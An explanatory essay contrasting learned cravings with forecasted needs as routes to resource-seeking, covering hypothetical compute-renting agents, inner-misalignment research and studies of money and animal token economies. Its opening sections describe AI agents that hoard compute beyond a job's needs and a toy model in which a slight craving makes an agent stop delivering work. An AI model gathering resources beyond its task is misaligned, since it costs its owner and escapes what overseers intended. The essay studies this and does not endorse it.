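# Learned Cravings and Forecasted Needs: Two Routes to Resource-Seeking in Agents

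## What are the two routes to seeking resources?

Resource-seeking is behaviour that gathers things useful for many ends, such as money, food stores, energy or computing power. People, animals that hide food for the winter and some computer programs all do it. It has at least two sources. The agent may have been rewarded so often for gathering a resource that it now pursues the resource for its own sake, or it may have worked out that it will need the resource later.

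Suppose two programs run data-analysis jobs for different companies, and each rents its own compute, meaning processor time on machines in a data centre. On Monday morning, each has a job that four machines could finish by noon, but each rents ten, at the same price. The first program, the craving agent, rents extra machines because training runs with spare machines tended to finish early, and finishing early earned reward. Each reward made renting a little more likely, and the agent now rents spare machines whatever the job. The second program, the forecasting agent, has seen in the order book that three large jobs are due on Thursday. It expects machines to be scarce by then, so it is holding six in reserve.

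An agent is a person, animal or program that chooses actions to pursue some outcome. A resource is something useful for many ends. A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps an agent's situation to its actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define it in the standard way, as a function from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. For example, when one small job is waiting and Thursday is full, a policy might be to rent ten machines with probability 0.9 and four with probability 0.1. A policy specifies what an agent does but not why, so two agents that work very differently can have the same policy.

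Reward is the signal that training or experience uses to strengthen the behaviour before it, and reinforcement is that strengthening. For a program, reward is usually a number that the training software computes. An agent may want something other than reward. The craving agent came to pursue spare machines, which were correlated with the number, and it may never have represented the number itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose for which training shapes a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, yet people seldom care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

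Compute is an instrumental good, which means it is valued only for what it helps to obtain, such as the results of a calculation. A learned craving is a drive, created by reinforcement, towards an instrumental good, and it no longer depends on the good's usefulness. A forecasted need is a future use of a resource that the agent predicts and provides for now. If a customer cancels the Thursday jobs, the forecasting agent's prediction was wrong and it has wasted money, but it was still providing for a need it foresaw. A craving can also turn out well by luck, since the craving agent will have machines to spare and look prudent if there is an unexpected rush on Thursday.

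"Craving" here means a pattern of control over behaviour and doesn't imply any feeling. This use is closer to ordinary talk about wanting than it may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held philosophical theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A more careful version adds that the agent must believe the actions are likely to work. Pleasure and longing often accompany a desire but aren't part of the definition. Some philosophers disagree, among them Galen Strawson, who argues that desire requires consciousness. We can study the two programs without settling that dispute, because a program that keeps renting machines it has no use for costs the same whether or not it feels anything. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use "motivation" in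 a similar way. They describe an AI system as having a motivation towards some outcome in order to predict its decisions, without making any claim about its internal mechanisms.

Money is the familiar human example. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people often desire it "in and for itself". Lea and Webley (2006) named both possibilities in their title, *Money as tool, money as drug*.

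### Origin, present computation and final value

Discussion of the two routes tends to conflate three questions: how the tendency arose (origin), what computation produces the behaviour now (present computation), and whether the agent values the resource for itself or only for its uses (final value). In the story of the two programs, the craving agent acquired the tendency through reinforcement, acts on it from habit, and values the resource as an end in itself. The forecasting agent arrived at it through reasoning, acts on it by planning, and values the resource only as a means. The answers may not group this way in other agents.

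The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two processes that can produce desires. The first is reasoning, which produces desires for means. An agent that already wants some result, and concludes that a certain step would make it more likely, comes to want that step. In a rational agent, the new desire is stronger the more the agent wants the result and the more useful the step appears. The second process is association, which may make an agent want something for its own sake. For example, a small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. If the child notices that she helps, it will want her there as a means. But on a proposal that the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, the repeated pairing also tends to make the child want her presence for its own sake, even if it hasn't noticed that she helps. The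 child's attachment can therefore come from both processes at once.

Final value can be mixed in the same way. To want something intrinsically is to want it at least partly for itself, so an agent can also want it for other reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, a program could keep two of its six spare machines for Thursday and the other four for no further purpose.

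A single choice rarely reveals which kind of value motivated it. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

Present computation concerns what happens inside the agent. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. They insist that this is a matter of internal structure, which behaviour alone does not establish. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching, because its designer did that earlier. An agent that rents machines could resemble the bottle cap. Training may have given it a fixed rule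 to add six machines for each new job, which it follows without predicting what the machines will do.

A rule that rigid may not amount to wanting machines. The encyclopedia reports a similar worry about the simplest theory of desire, which implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. A real craving probably involves some flexibility, such as trying another supplier when the usual one is out of machines. Still, the rigid rule and the flexible pursuit are ends of a continuous range, and reinforcement can produce behaviour anywhere along it.

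### Why planning does not settle the matter

Reinforcement can produce planners as well as habits, so a sign of planning does not necessarily point to a forecasted need. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The program had learned by reinforcement and had no built-in explicit model of how the board responds to moves.

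Bush and colleagues adopt a definition of planning that requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They found all three in the program. They could predict from its internal activity, square by square, where it would push boxes later in the game. On one board, it planned a promising route, detected that the route was blocked, and planned a longer one. The researchers could also steer the program's moves by altering these internal plans.

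Reinforcement could also have produced the forecasting agent. If consulting the order book led to finished jobs, and finished jobs led to reward, then reinforcement would have strengthened the consulting and the forecasting along with the renting. The agent would still be renting machines because it expects to need them on Thursday, even though past reward produced its whole tendency to do so. We therefore can't infer much about which route an agent's resource-seeking takes from the fact that reinforcement shaped it.

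An agent can also plan to satisfy a craving. Hubinger and colleagues describe an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded in training for clean floors but has come to value the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It plans to collect as much dust as it can. As long as the floor is the easiest place to find dust, these plans leave the floor clean and the robot earns a good score. When it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil to get more dust.

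An agent with a craving for machines might be just as resourceful. It could track prices for months, compare leases, and buy ahead of shortages it foresees, all in order to have machines. Its forecasts might all be accurate, but it would have no forecasted need, because its calculations don't include any later job for the machines.

These mixed cases show that the two terms describe different aspects of mechanism and directly conflict only on final value, meaning whether the agent values the resource for its own sake. A learned craving comes from reinforcement, and the agent values the resource whether or not it is useful. The term leaves open how the agent goes about getting it. With a forecasted need, a prediction produces the behaviour and the agent values the resource for a later use, but how it came to make such predictions is left open.

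### Where the two agents part ways

As long as spare machines are useful, an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it also values them for their own sake. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple example in which pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight will both press as often as they can, so training that scores only behaviour doesn't favour either one. If someone then cuts the wire to the lamp, the agent that values lamplight has no more reason to press once it finds out, while the agent that values presses will carry on. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point about AI systems in general, that several motivations can do equally well in training and lead to different behaviour afterwards.

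The two renting programs differ in the same way. If the Thursday customers cancel, the forecasting agent gives back its six spare machines once it learns of the cancellation, while the craving agent keeps its spare machines because it never held them for those jobs. An observer also needs changes like this to tell the two routes apart.

How much the agent loses from this difference depends on its environment, which Marklund and colleagues make precise with a three-state model. The states can be read as waiting for a job, holding a rented machine, and delivering finished work. The agent loses nothing while waiting, loses 1 per step while holding the machine, and earns a large amount, *M*, for each delivery. It can deliver only after holding a machine, and after each delivery it goes back to waiting, usually for a long time. It can also hold the machine indefinitely.

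Let *M* be 100 and the average wait 98 steps. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose a mild craving makes the agent count each step of holding a machine as +5 instead of −1. By this distorted measure, a full round is worth 105, or 1.05 per step, while holding the machine forever is worth 5 per step. The agent therefore holds the machine and never delivers anything again, losing its owner 1 per step, the worst result the model allows.

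Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for their three-state model. If the reward for delivery is large enough and the wait is long enough, even a slight tendency to treat the value of the means as reward leads to the worst result. The long wait is essential. With an average wait of 2 steps, a full round takes 4 steps and is worth about 26 per step by the distorted measure, well above the 5 for sitting still. The agent then has the same craving but keeps delivering work, as an agent without the craving would.

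## Do people want money as a tool or as a drug?

People gather money much as the two programs gather machines, and an observer has the same trouble telling why. Lea and Webley, psychologists at the University of Exeter, addressed the question in a long 2006 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published with twenty-three commentaries and a reply. They wanted to explain in biological terms why money is so attractive to an evolved animal.

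Money is both an incentive and a reinforcer. People are more likely to do something when they expect it to bring money, and they tend to repeat what has brought them money before. Food and sex affect behaviour in the same ways, but their attraction has an obvious evolutionary history, since they matter for survival or reproduction and related species seek them too. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for it. Besides, people who grow up without money soon take to it when they move somewhere that uses it. Whatever draws people to money must therefore have already existed for some other reason.

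The psychologist Adrian Furnham doubted that there was so much to explain, arguing that money at work mostly prevents dissatisfaction and that many people associate it with worry. Lea and Webley replied with, among other things, a 1953 experiment in which a researcher named Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and in some cases hypnosis, they lasted about 75 seconds, and when Schwab offered them five dollars to beat their record, they lasted about 110. So money can be a strong incentive, but the patients may have wanted it for what it would buy, since five dollars then was worth about thirty in 2006.

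### Tools and functionless motivators

According to what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only to the extent that, they can exchange it for other things. On this view, money needs no biological explanation of its own, just as a screwdriver needs none once we know why people want to join pieces of wood. Money can have several uses and still be a tool. People pay with it, compare prices in it and save it, and if it also brings status or protection, those are further uses. Someone who wants money in this way resembles the forecasting agent, which values machines only for the jobs they will do.

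Lea and Webley base Drug Theory on things that attract people without giving them any evolutionary benefit. They begin with ordinary drugs, such as nicotine and morphine, which act on receptors that evolved to respond to the body's own chemicals. They then extend the idea to perceptual drugs, such as saccharin, which affects the tongue much as sugar does but provides no nourishment. They group saccharin with the cardboard discs that male grayling butterflies pursued and the striped knitting needle that herring gull chicks begged from in well-known experiments. Their third category is cognitive drugs, whose effect depends on what a person understands. Erotic writing looks nothing like a body, yet it arouses people, but only if they can read the language. Fiction makes readers cry over deaths that never happened.

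Lea and Webley use "drug" loosely to mean a "functionless motivator", something that has no biological significance in itself but attracts because it affects the brain, behaviour or mind in the same way as something that does. They think money is sometimes a drug in this sense. A drug need not be addictive under this definition. They write that the comparison would be less attractive if money turned out not to be addictive, but that Drug Theory would collapse if money never motivated anyone without serving a function.

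"Function" here means a contribution to survival and reproduction, so the distinction between tool and drug differs from the distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself. Another commentator, Federico Sanabria, points out that people can use money as a tool for getting crack cocaine. Someone who wants money only for that purpose values it as a means, although the purpose is biologically harmful. Conversely, a person could love money for its own sake and raise more children because of it. Most of Lea and Webley's examples bear on both distinctions, but a few bear on only one.

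### The evidence against a more elaborate tool account

A plain Tool Theory, on which people value money at exactly its purchasing power, is easy to refute. A more elaborate version is harder to refute, and part of it comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel. In *Philosophy of money* (1900), he called money the purest example of a tool and argued that a sum of money is worth more than any one thing it can buy. Someone with a hundred pounds can buy a hundred-pound coat or any number of other things, and that freedom of choice has a value of its own. Money also lets its holder choose when to use it. Fish caught in summer soon spoil and furs are no use until winter, but money is as useful now as later.

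An elaborate tool account can count choice, security and status among the uses of money. On this account, people may also judge usefulness by rough shortcuts, and so make mistakes about money without wanting it for itself. Lea and Webley offer several kinds of evidence that people want money for more than its usefulness, and each should be judged by whether this stronger version of the tool account could also explain it.

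Money illusion is the tendency to judge sums by their face value instead of by what they will buy. Suppose a worker's pay goes up by 2 per cent in a year when prices go up by 4 per cent. The pay now buys about 2 per cent less, but a worker with money illusion feels better off. Theoretical economists dismissed the idea for decades, but experiments and surveys have since found the illusion in investors and small firms as well as shoppers. Lea and Webley conclude that the psychological effect of money has become partly separate from what money can do. This is true, but the reason may only be a mistake in arithmetic rather than a desire for money itself, since the face value is printed on the payslip and working out the real value takes effort. One of Lea and Webley's own examples supports this reading. The value of child support payments from absent fathers in the United States has gradually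 fallen, partly, it seems, because of money illusion among judges and lawyers as well as parents. The judges and lawyers were dealing with money that other people would pay and receive, so a craving for it can hardly explain their error.

The research on coin sizes has a similar weakness. Bruner and Goodman reported in 1947 that children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Lea found in 1981 that people remembered British coins as larger under their old names than under their new decimal names. The coins were identical, but a decade of inflation had made them less valuable. Lea and Webley take these findings to mean that the value of money interferes with normal perception, and they do not see how a Tool Theory could account for this. But people may use value as a clue to size, since more valuable coins are often bigger. These studies also measured perception and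 memory, and nobody had to work for a coin or give one up.

Attachment to obsolete currency is closer to a direct test, because the money stops working and we can see whether people still want it. Mostly they do not. Lea and Webley acknowledge that people abandon a collapsing currency very quickly, as Tool Theory implies. Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino illustrate their commentary with a 1923 photograph of a German woman lighting a fire with worthless banknotes. The remaining evidence for Drug Theory is that some people keep a few old or foreign coins, but Lea and Webley have only anecdotes about this, and souvenir-hunting might also explain it. They also note that people in countries with high inflation lose interest in the local currency but still want dollars, which they take as a sign of lasting confidence in money in general. But dollars still buy things, so a person who wanted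 money only as a tool would do the same.

Resistance to new money is harder to interpret. When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was hostile, and in an experiment people spent the coins faster than the notes. Americans have repeatedly declined to use dollar coins. Lea and Webley take all this as a sign of attachment to particular notes and coins, although they cite an analysis by Caskey and St. Laurent that explains the American case in entirely practical terms. Credit and debit cards, however, caught on quickly in many countries.

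The limits on money as a gift are firmer evidence that money is socially special. Young adults in Britain told researchers that money was not an appropriate present for their mothers, though a book token with a printed value was much more acceptable. Money would be the best gift if presents only transferred purchasing power, but people also give them to show that they have thought about the recipient. Money does this badly, and as David Booth points out in his commentary, giving it instead of a well-chosen object shows a lack of empathy. The rules also vary by place, and in Ghana a gift of money can be a sign of respect. Most importantly, we cannot infer from a rule against giving money whether people crave it, because a mother who would be offended by a banknote may still be very glad of a pay rise.

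Misers are the clearest case for Drug Theory because they appear to want money without wanting to use it. Lea and Webley quote Simmel's remark that "for the miser, all other goods lie at the periphery of existence," and they distinguish this kind of hoarding from saving for emergencies or investment. Some misers may still be buying a feeling of security, in which case they overestimate a real use of money. But it is hard to see money as a tool for someone who knows that every conceivable need is covered and keeps hoarding anyway. Such people seem to be very rare, however. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett complain that Lea and Webley cite no studies of how common true miserliness is, and Lea and Webley agree in their reply that misers are unusual.

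Lea and Webley acknowledge that the evidence for money addiction more broadly is thin. Most of the writing on it is popular, and clinical psychologists have made little use of the idea. Much of it concerns overwork, compulsive gambling or compulsive shopping, and a compulsion to spend money differs from a craving to have it. Ross and Spurrett add that problem gamblers do not appear to value money for its own sake. They are addicted to gambling and use money to do it.

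Finally, Lea and Webley cite a brain study by McClure and colleagues (2004), which found that offers of immediate money activated regions associated with immediate reward. The money was in fact a voucher for an online bookshop, so participants could not receive a book for days. Lea and Webley argue that if people valued money only for what it brings later, the voucher should have had the same effect as a delayed reward. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who broadly supports them, says the participants consumed the prize emotionally as soon as they got it.

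The inference is weaker than it looks, because the brain also responds to signs of a coming reward. Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace, psychologists at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, cite recordings from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. These neurons fire in much the same way when a stimulus predicts a reward as when the reward arrives. A voucher could therefore produce an immediate response even if people valued it only for the books it buys. In other scans, money activated some of the same areas as cocaine, but so did food. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe describe studies in which people who had missed a meal or two showed brain activity similar to that of addicts waiting for a dose. Food is clearly a biologically useful reward, so this overlap does not show whether people want money as a drug or as a tool.

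### Can either theory be wrong?

Lea and Webley admit that a sophisticated enough version of either metaphor, tool or drug, could almost certainly cover everything they explain by the other. They also concede that their evidence could look like a mix of marginal effects with separate causes, but they reply that the effects look marginal only to someone who has already decided that Tool Theory explains the rest. If money is sometimes a drug, they argue, part of its everyday attraction may be drug-like too. That is possible, but then the everyday attraction isn't evidence for either theory, and their case rests entirely on the exceptions.

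Several commentators think the distinction is stretched too far. Ross and Spurrett argue that sex, food and alcohol are all both tools and drugs, since most human sex is recreational, people in rich countries eat for pleasure, and a drink in a bar sometimes leads to children. Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee, recalls a professor who thought of a car only as transport but bought his wife a Mercedes convertible, which she drove for the joy of it. If that makes the car a drug, then almost anything people enjoy is a drug too. Lea and Webley reply that Tool Theory and Drug Theory are classes of theory, useful for sorting the more specific proposals that should be tested.

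Kemp and Grace derived a test, which is the most useful contribution in the commentaries. They looked at "near-money", meaning currencies that can buy only a few things, such as frequent-flyer miles. Like money, miles come with accounts and balances. Kemp and Grace reasoned that if ordinary money is part tool and part drug, miles should keep much of its drug-like appeal but be far less useful as a tool, so people should overvalue miles even more than they overvalue money.

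Two studies fit the prediction. In Britain, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth £7 to £12. In New Zealand, they would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 Air New Zealand points. Based on the price of a cheap ticket, the points were worth NZ$12.50, and the airline put its own cost at NZ$3.61. The typical respondent offered at least four times what the points were worth. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members, whose median was NZ$20.

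Lea and Webley welcomed this as evidence that people overvalue money. But it shows only that people overvalue miles, which a tool account can easily explain: the exchange rate is obscure, and people guess badly. Members might also reasonably pay extra for the last few points they need for a flight. Kemp and Grace say that nobody had tested the idea rigorously. A better experiment would tell people exactly what the points will buy and then ask for new offers. If the offers fell to the true value, people had misjudged how useful the points were, but if they stayed high, something else was attracting people to the points.

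Another experiment in the commentaries fits neither theory well. Arthur Markman and colleagues offered raffle tickets to German students who smoked and had just sat through a long lecture. Some had been allowed a cigarette and others had not, and the prize was either three cartons of cigarettes or about the same value in cash. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy a present need. Students who badly wanted to smoke rarely bought tickets for the cash, while those who had just smoked bought them fairly often. Markman and colleagues count this in favour of Drug Theory, because someone who saw money as an all-purpose tool would have recognised that cash buys cigarettes. The result does count against a perfectly rational tool user, but if the students craved money, wanting a cigarette could override that craving.

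The question remains open. Psychologists who study how money affects people still list the tool and drug account alongside others, such as the proposals that money makes people feel self-sufficient or puts them in a frame of mind suited to market dealings.

### Instincts for trade and play

Drug Theory explains little until we know what money imitates. Saccharin imitates sugar, and the knitting needle imitated a parent gull's bill. Lea and Webley suggest that money imitates the satisfactions of trading and of playing with objects.

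The argument about trade begins with reciprocal altruism, which the biologist Robert Trivers described in 1971. An animal can gain by making a sacrifice to help an unrelated animal if the other is likely to return the help later. This works best in intelligent, long-lived species that stay in stable groups, such as humans. Lea and Webley point out that when people do this, we usually call it trade. If trade benefited our ancestors for long enough, natural selection may have made it enjoyable in itself, as it did with eating. Money would then give people the satisfaction of a good exchange even when they exchange nothing of value.

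The second instinct is simpler. Children like small things that they can hold and carry about, and coins fit that description. Children also swap such things in the playground long before they have much to do with shops. Lea and Webley think the two instincts reinforce each other, since children pretend to trade and also swap the things they play with.

This proposal explains some of the evidence much better than the rest. If money signals trade, and people trade with outsiders, then paying a relative for a kindness implies that the relative is an outsider, which would explain why money is an awkward gift. But Ainslie asks why altruism or play should make coins look larger than they are, or stop people from noticing inflation. Lea and Webley predict that money should become a less effective tool as it turns into figures on a screen, which nobody can play with. They mention stories of people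 who lose control of their spending with each new form of money. But the pound coin was a better plaything than the note it replaced, and people spent it faster.

Two other commentators, Booth and Paul Bouissac, proposed an instinct to hoard. Many animals hoard, sometimes to no purpose. Laboratory rats, for example, will hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac adds that some patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes compulsively collect things. He suggests that this part of the brain normally restrains an old drive to collect, and that money is one more thing to collect. Lea and Webley reply that most people are not collectors of money and save less than they mean to. This does not fully answer Bouissac, because he expects healthy people to keep the drive under control.

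Siegfried Dewitte, a marketing researcher at the University of Leuven, argued for an instinct for autonomy. People will pay to keep their options open, and money protects them from having to depend on others. If the underlying instinct were for fair exchange, he said, people should be as keen to pay what they owe as to receive what they are due, but they seem happy to live on credit. Lea and Webley disputed some of his facts, noting that people often prefer to pay in advance for things that do not last. They accepted that autonomy and status are powerful motives, but thought that trade is more directly connected with money. It is, but that is only a reason to suspect that the instinct is for trade. Brain research could in principle provide stronger evidence, and Lea and Webley expected it to find a region that responds to opportunities for trade. Ross and Spurrett replied that nobody had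 found one.

### Means that become ends

If money does imitate trade or play, its appeal is not a learned craving as defined earlier. A learned craving depends on a history in which money came before other good things, as spare machines came before reward for the craving agent. Resemblance can work without any history of reward, as when a gull chick begs from a knitting needle without training. An attraction based on association should also weaken in time if money stops leading to anything, while one based on resemblance should last, just as saccharin stays sweet for people who know it has no food value.

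Lea and Webley include two earlier accounts under Drug Theory, B. F. Skinner's of money as a reinforcer linked to many different rewards and Gordon Allport's of motives that outlive the needs they came from, because neither requires a person to be thinking of what money can buy. Their own proposal also involves learning, since they stress that no child is born wanting money. Calling money a drug therefore leaves open whether the attraction comes from resemblance, from reinforcement or from some mixture.

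John Stuart Mill had described the learned version long before. He wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and that its worth lies only in the things it will buy. But people come to desire money for itself because they associate it with those things. One sign of this change, according to Mill, is that the desire to have money can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy are fading. A forecasting agent would instead want less money as it foresaw fewer uses for it.

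Mill held that people desire only happiness, so he had to add that money becomes part of a person's happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a plain contradiction, because Mill had argued that people desire only pleasure and then granted that they desire money as well. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why defenders of Tool Theory have to exclude the satisfaction of having money from the uses of money. A miser presumably enjoys having money. If that enjoyment counted as a use, every miser would be using a tool, and no evidence could count against the theory.

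Mill also separates desire from habit. A person may start doing something out of desire and keep doing it out of habit after the desire has gone. Some people who accumulate money may be like this. They would keep working and saving as before, but they would not be especially pleased to get more.

According to Lea and Webley, Simmel thought that people come to desire money for itself because it has unlimited uses. Foresight plays a part in this, since a person who expects money to be useful for almost any purpose has good reason to want it before choosing one. That person may never choose a purpose, and an observer would then find it hard to tell them from someone who has given up on purposes altogether.

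The commentators who study conditioning thought that association could fully explain why people want money, without appealing to instincts or calling money a drug. Romanowich and colleagues argue that money is attractive because it has accompanied so many good things, and that people lose interest once it no longer does, as Germans did during the hyperinflation of 1923. Kemp and Grace add that learned avoidance can be very persistent. In one experiment, dogs that had learned to jump a hurdle to escape a shock kept jumping long after the shocks stopped. A workaholic who has never been poor may be avoiding poverty in the same way.

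Lea and Webley reply that the theory needs several steps and that the animal evidence supports only the first. A token that has accompanied food does become rewarding to an animal. But nearly all the experiments used a single kind of reward, and the token lost its attraction once the animal was no longer hungry. To explain money, a token would have to be linked to many rewards, keep its attraction whatever the animal needed, and become unusually powerful as a result. Researchers had found it very difficult to link a token to even two rewards. The best-known human evidence comes from token economies, programmes in which patients in institutions such as psychiatric hospitals earn tokens and exchange them for goods and privileges. These programmes often work well, but the patients already knew what money was and may have understood the tokens as another kind of money.

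## How does reinforcement make a means wanted for itself?

A conditioned reinforcer is a neutral thing that comes to strengthen behaviour because it has accompanied reward. It can be a sound as well as an object. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that Skinner described a click that first accompanied food and later reinforced lever-pressing when no food came. Dog trainers who use clickers rely on the same effect. A token is an object or symbol that its holder can exchange for something else, and token experiments are the closest that animal laboratory research comes to studying money.

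### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

In the 1930s John Wolfe, a researcher at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, taught six young chimpanzees to use a vending machine that gave one grape for each white poker chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), the apes had shown little interest in the chips before, but once they could buy grapes with them, they scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. Wolfe also threw them brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the apes grabbed slugs and chips with equal enthusiasm, but within a few days they ignored the slugs.

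Wolfe then tested whether the chimpanzees would work for chips. He built a machine with a heavy handle that gave the ape one grape per lift. The apes worked just as readily when he loaded it with chips they could spend later, but they would not lift the handle for brass slugs. In 1937, Cowles used food tokens as incentives for learning. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) count both studies as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to the food it buys.

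The chips had clearly become reinforcers, but it is less clear that any ape wanted them for their own sake. The best candidate is a six-year-old male called Moos. In ten minutes, he earned 185 chips by lifting an eighteen-pound handle, brushing each chip to the floor to save time. Natural History calls him "money-mad". But Moos slowed down as the pile grew, and Wolfe suspected that the pile was the reason, not tiredness. When Wolfe gave him thirty chips before the next session, Moos lifted the handle only thirteen times. He almost always lifted it at least a hundred times when he started with none. Moos seems to have worked until he had enough chips to spend, although a craving for chips might also ease once an ape had plenty.

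Wolfe's experiment with thirst is more informative. As DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) recount it in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, chimpanzees chose between chips that bought water and chips that bought peanuts after sixteen hours without water or without food. The deprivation alternated between the two every two days, and all three animals generally chose the chip that matched their current need. An ape that valued chips only as chips would have had no reason to switch. We can't tell whether the apes were thinking ahead to the drink or had learned by repetition which chip to choose when thirsty, since the alternation gave them many chances to learn.

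Some writers thought the chips served as symbols, and that the chimpanzees had therefore shown higher mental processes. In *Cumulative Record*, Skinner recalls training a rat to behave in a similar way, to show that reinforcement could explain the behaviour. The rat's training shows that an animal can behave this way without understanding what a token is for, though the chimpanzees may still have understood.

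Only one animal from this period seems to have used tokens for no purpose, a monkey called Trader. A psychologist inspired by Wolfe's work gave him yellow chips, which bought nothing, and chips of other colours, which bought orange, peanuts, banana or bread. Trader usually chose well, but just after eating a lot of his favourite food, he sometimes handed over yellow chips. He also occasionally paid for bread, which he would not eat. Natural History suggests that he enjoyed making a deal, which would fit Lea and Webley's view. However, Trader used to swap straw and stones for visitors' peanuts at the San Diego zoo, so he may just have had a habit of handing things over. Neither explanation would make this a case of hoarding, since he was giving tokens away.

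Later researchers had rats press levers for marbles and pigeons peck keys to light small lamps that served as tokens. Timothy Hackenberg, who led much of the pigeon work, reviewed the field in 2009 and again in *Token reinforcement* (2018), which organises findings across species and settings by behavioural function and economic variables. Allen and Kupfer draw on both reviews in *Token Reinforcement* (2023) and describe any token system by three rules: what the animal must do to get a token, what it must do (or how long it must wait) before it can exchange tokens, and what it gets in exchange. They also complain, citing Hackenberg, that researchers have barely studied the processes behind a method therapists use almost everywhere.

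An agent may build up a hoard of tokens only because the rules make exchanging them take more effort. When DeFulio and colleagues raised the number of pecks needed to open an exchange period in steps from 1 to 100, their pigeons built up more tokens before exchanging them. People who live far from a shop buy more on each visit for the same reason.

### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Skinner argued in 1953 that when a token is linked to many rewards, as money is, its power to reinforce behaviour would not depend on any one need. An animal that has just eaten may still be thirsty or cold, so a token that buys food, water and warmth will nearly always be useful. Researchers call such a token a generalised reinforcer.

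This claim is weaker than it may sound, because an agent could still want a token after losing any one need but not after losing all of them. Someone who wanted money only for what it buys would also still want it when they weren't hungry. Evidence of a craving would have to show that the agent still wants the token when it wants nothing the token buys, or when the token buys nothing.

More than sixty years after Skinner proposed the idea, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) wrote that testing of it had "scarcely begun". Lea and Webley had described the difficulty of linking a token to even two rewards, but DeFulio and colleagues managed it with pigeons. Their birds could earn green tokens exchangeable for food, red tokens exchangeable for water, or white tokens exchangeable for either. When the birds were short of water, they earned more white tokens than tokens of the specific kinds, even though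 a white token is no better than a red one at the same price for a pigeon that only wants a drink. The white tokens' history of being linked to both rewards seems to have given them some extra attraction.

Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, made four of the same birds earn all their food and water with tokens. At five pecks per token, the pigeons earned about 200 in a ninety-minute session. Three of them mostly chose white tokens, but the fourth preferred the specific tokens, as it had in the earlier study. The researchers then required fifty pecks, or a hundred for one bird, for every token on the food side of the chamber. The pigeons earned white tokens on the water side, where each still took five pecks, and exchanged most of them for food on the other side. When the water-side tokens required more pecks instead, most of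 the birds did the reverse. Across these increases, the number of tokens they earned fell by only 18 per cent.

The next stage tested whether the pigeons would work for tokens they didn't need. When Andrade and Hackenberg gave them unlimited food and water outside the sessions, the average number of tokens they earned per session fell from 236 to 44. When the tokens could no longer be exchanged for anything, the birds almost stopped earning them within a few sessions, whether or not they had free food elsewhere. The birds had a long history with generalised tokens, which should have made the tokens attractive in their own right if Skinner's mechanism could do that.

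The birds still earned 44 tokens, but they were exchanging them for food, which they may have wanted even with plenty at home. Andrade and Hackenberg also ran sessions in which pecking led to food and water as before but no token lights came on. The birds still worked at 78 per cent of their previous rate, so the tokens can't explain most of the remaining effort. The researchers warn that other lights in the chamber, which appeared closer in time to the food, may have taken over the tokens' role.

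The best animal evidence on the other side is a 1987 experiment by Lubinski and Thompson, in which a flashing light that had accompanied food and water kept controlling animals' behaviour when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. As Andrade and Hackenberg point out, each test ran for only five trials, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. Russell and colleagues (2018) got a result with children that fits Skinner's prediction. According to Behaviorist Book Club, children who were full of snacks stopped working hard for them but kept working for tokens. But the tokens still bought other things, so this again shows only that a token can keep working as a reinforcer after losing one of its uses. A later experiment compared tokens with a history of exchange, tokens without one, and ordinary rewards. Its abstract, also on Behaviorist Book Club, concludes that the exchangeable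 tokens may work as reinforcers but less consistently than the ordinary rewards.

There is some doubt that tokens always reinforce. In *Pigeons' choices with token stimuli in concurrent variable-interval schedules*, pigeons earned tokens on two keys, and in some conditions the tokens for one key were visible while those for the other were hidden. The birds preferred the key with hidden tokens. This makes more sense if the token lights worked mainly as signals of how far away the food was than if the birds liked having tokens.

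### How value passes from food to token to lever

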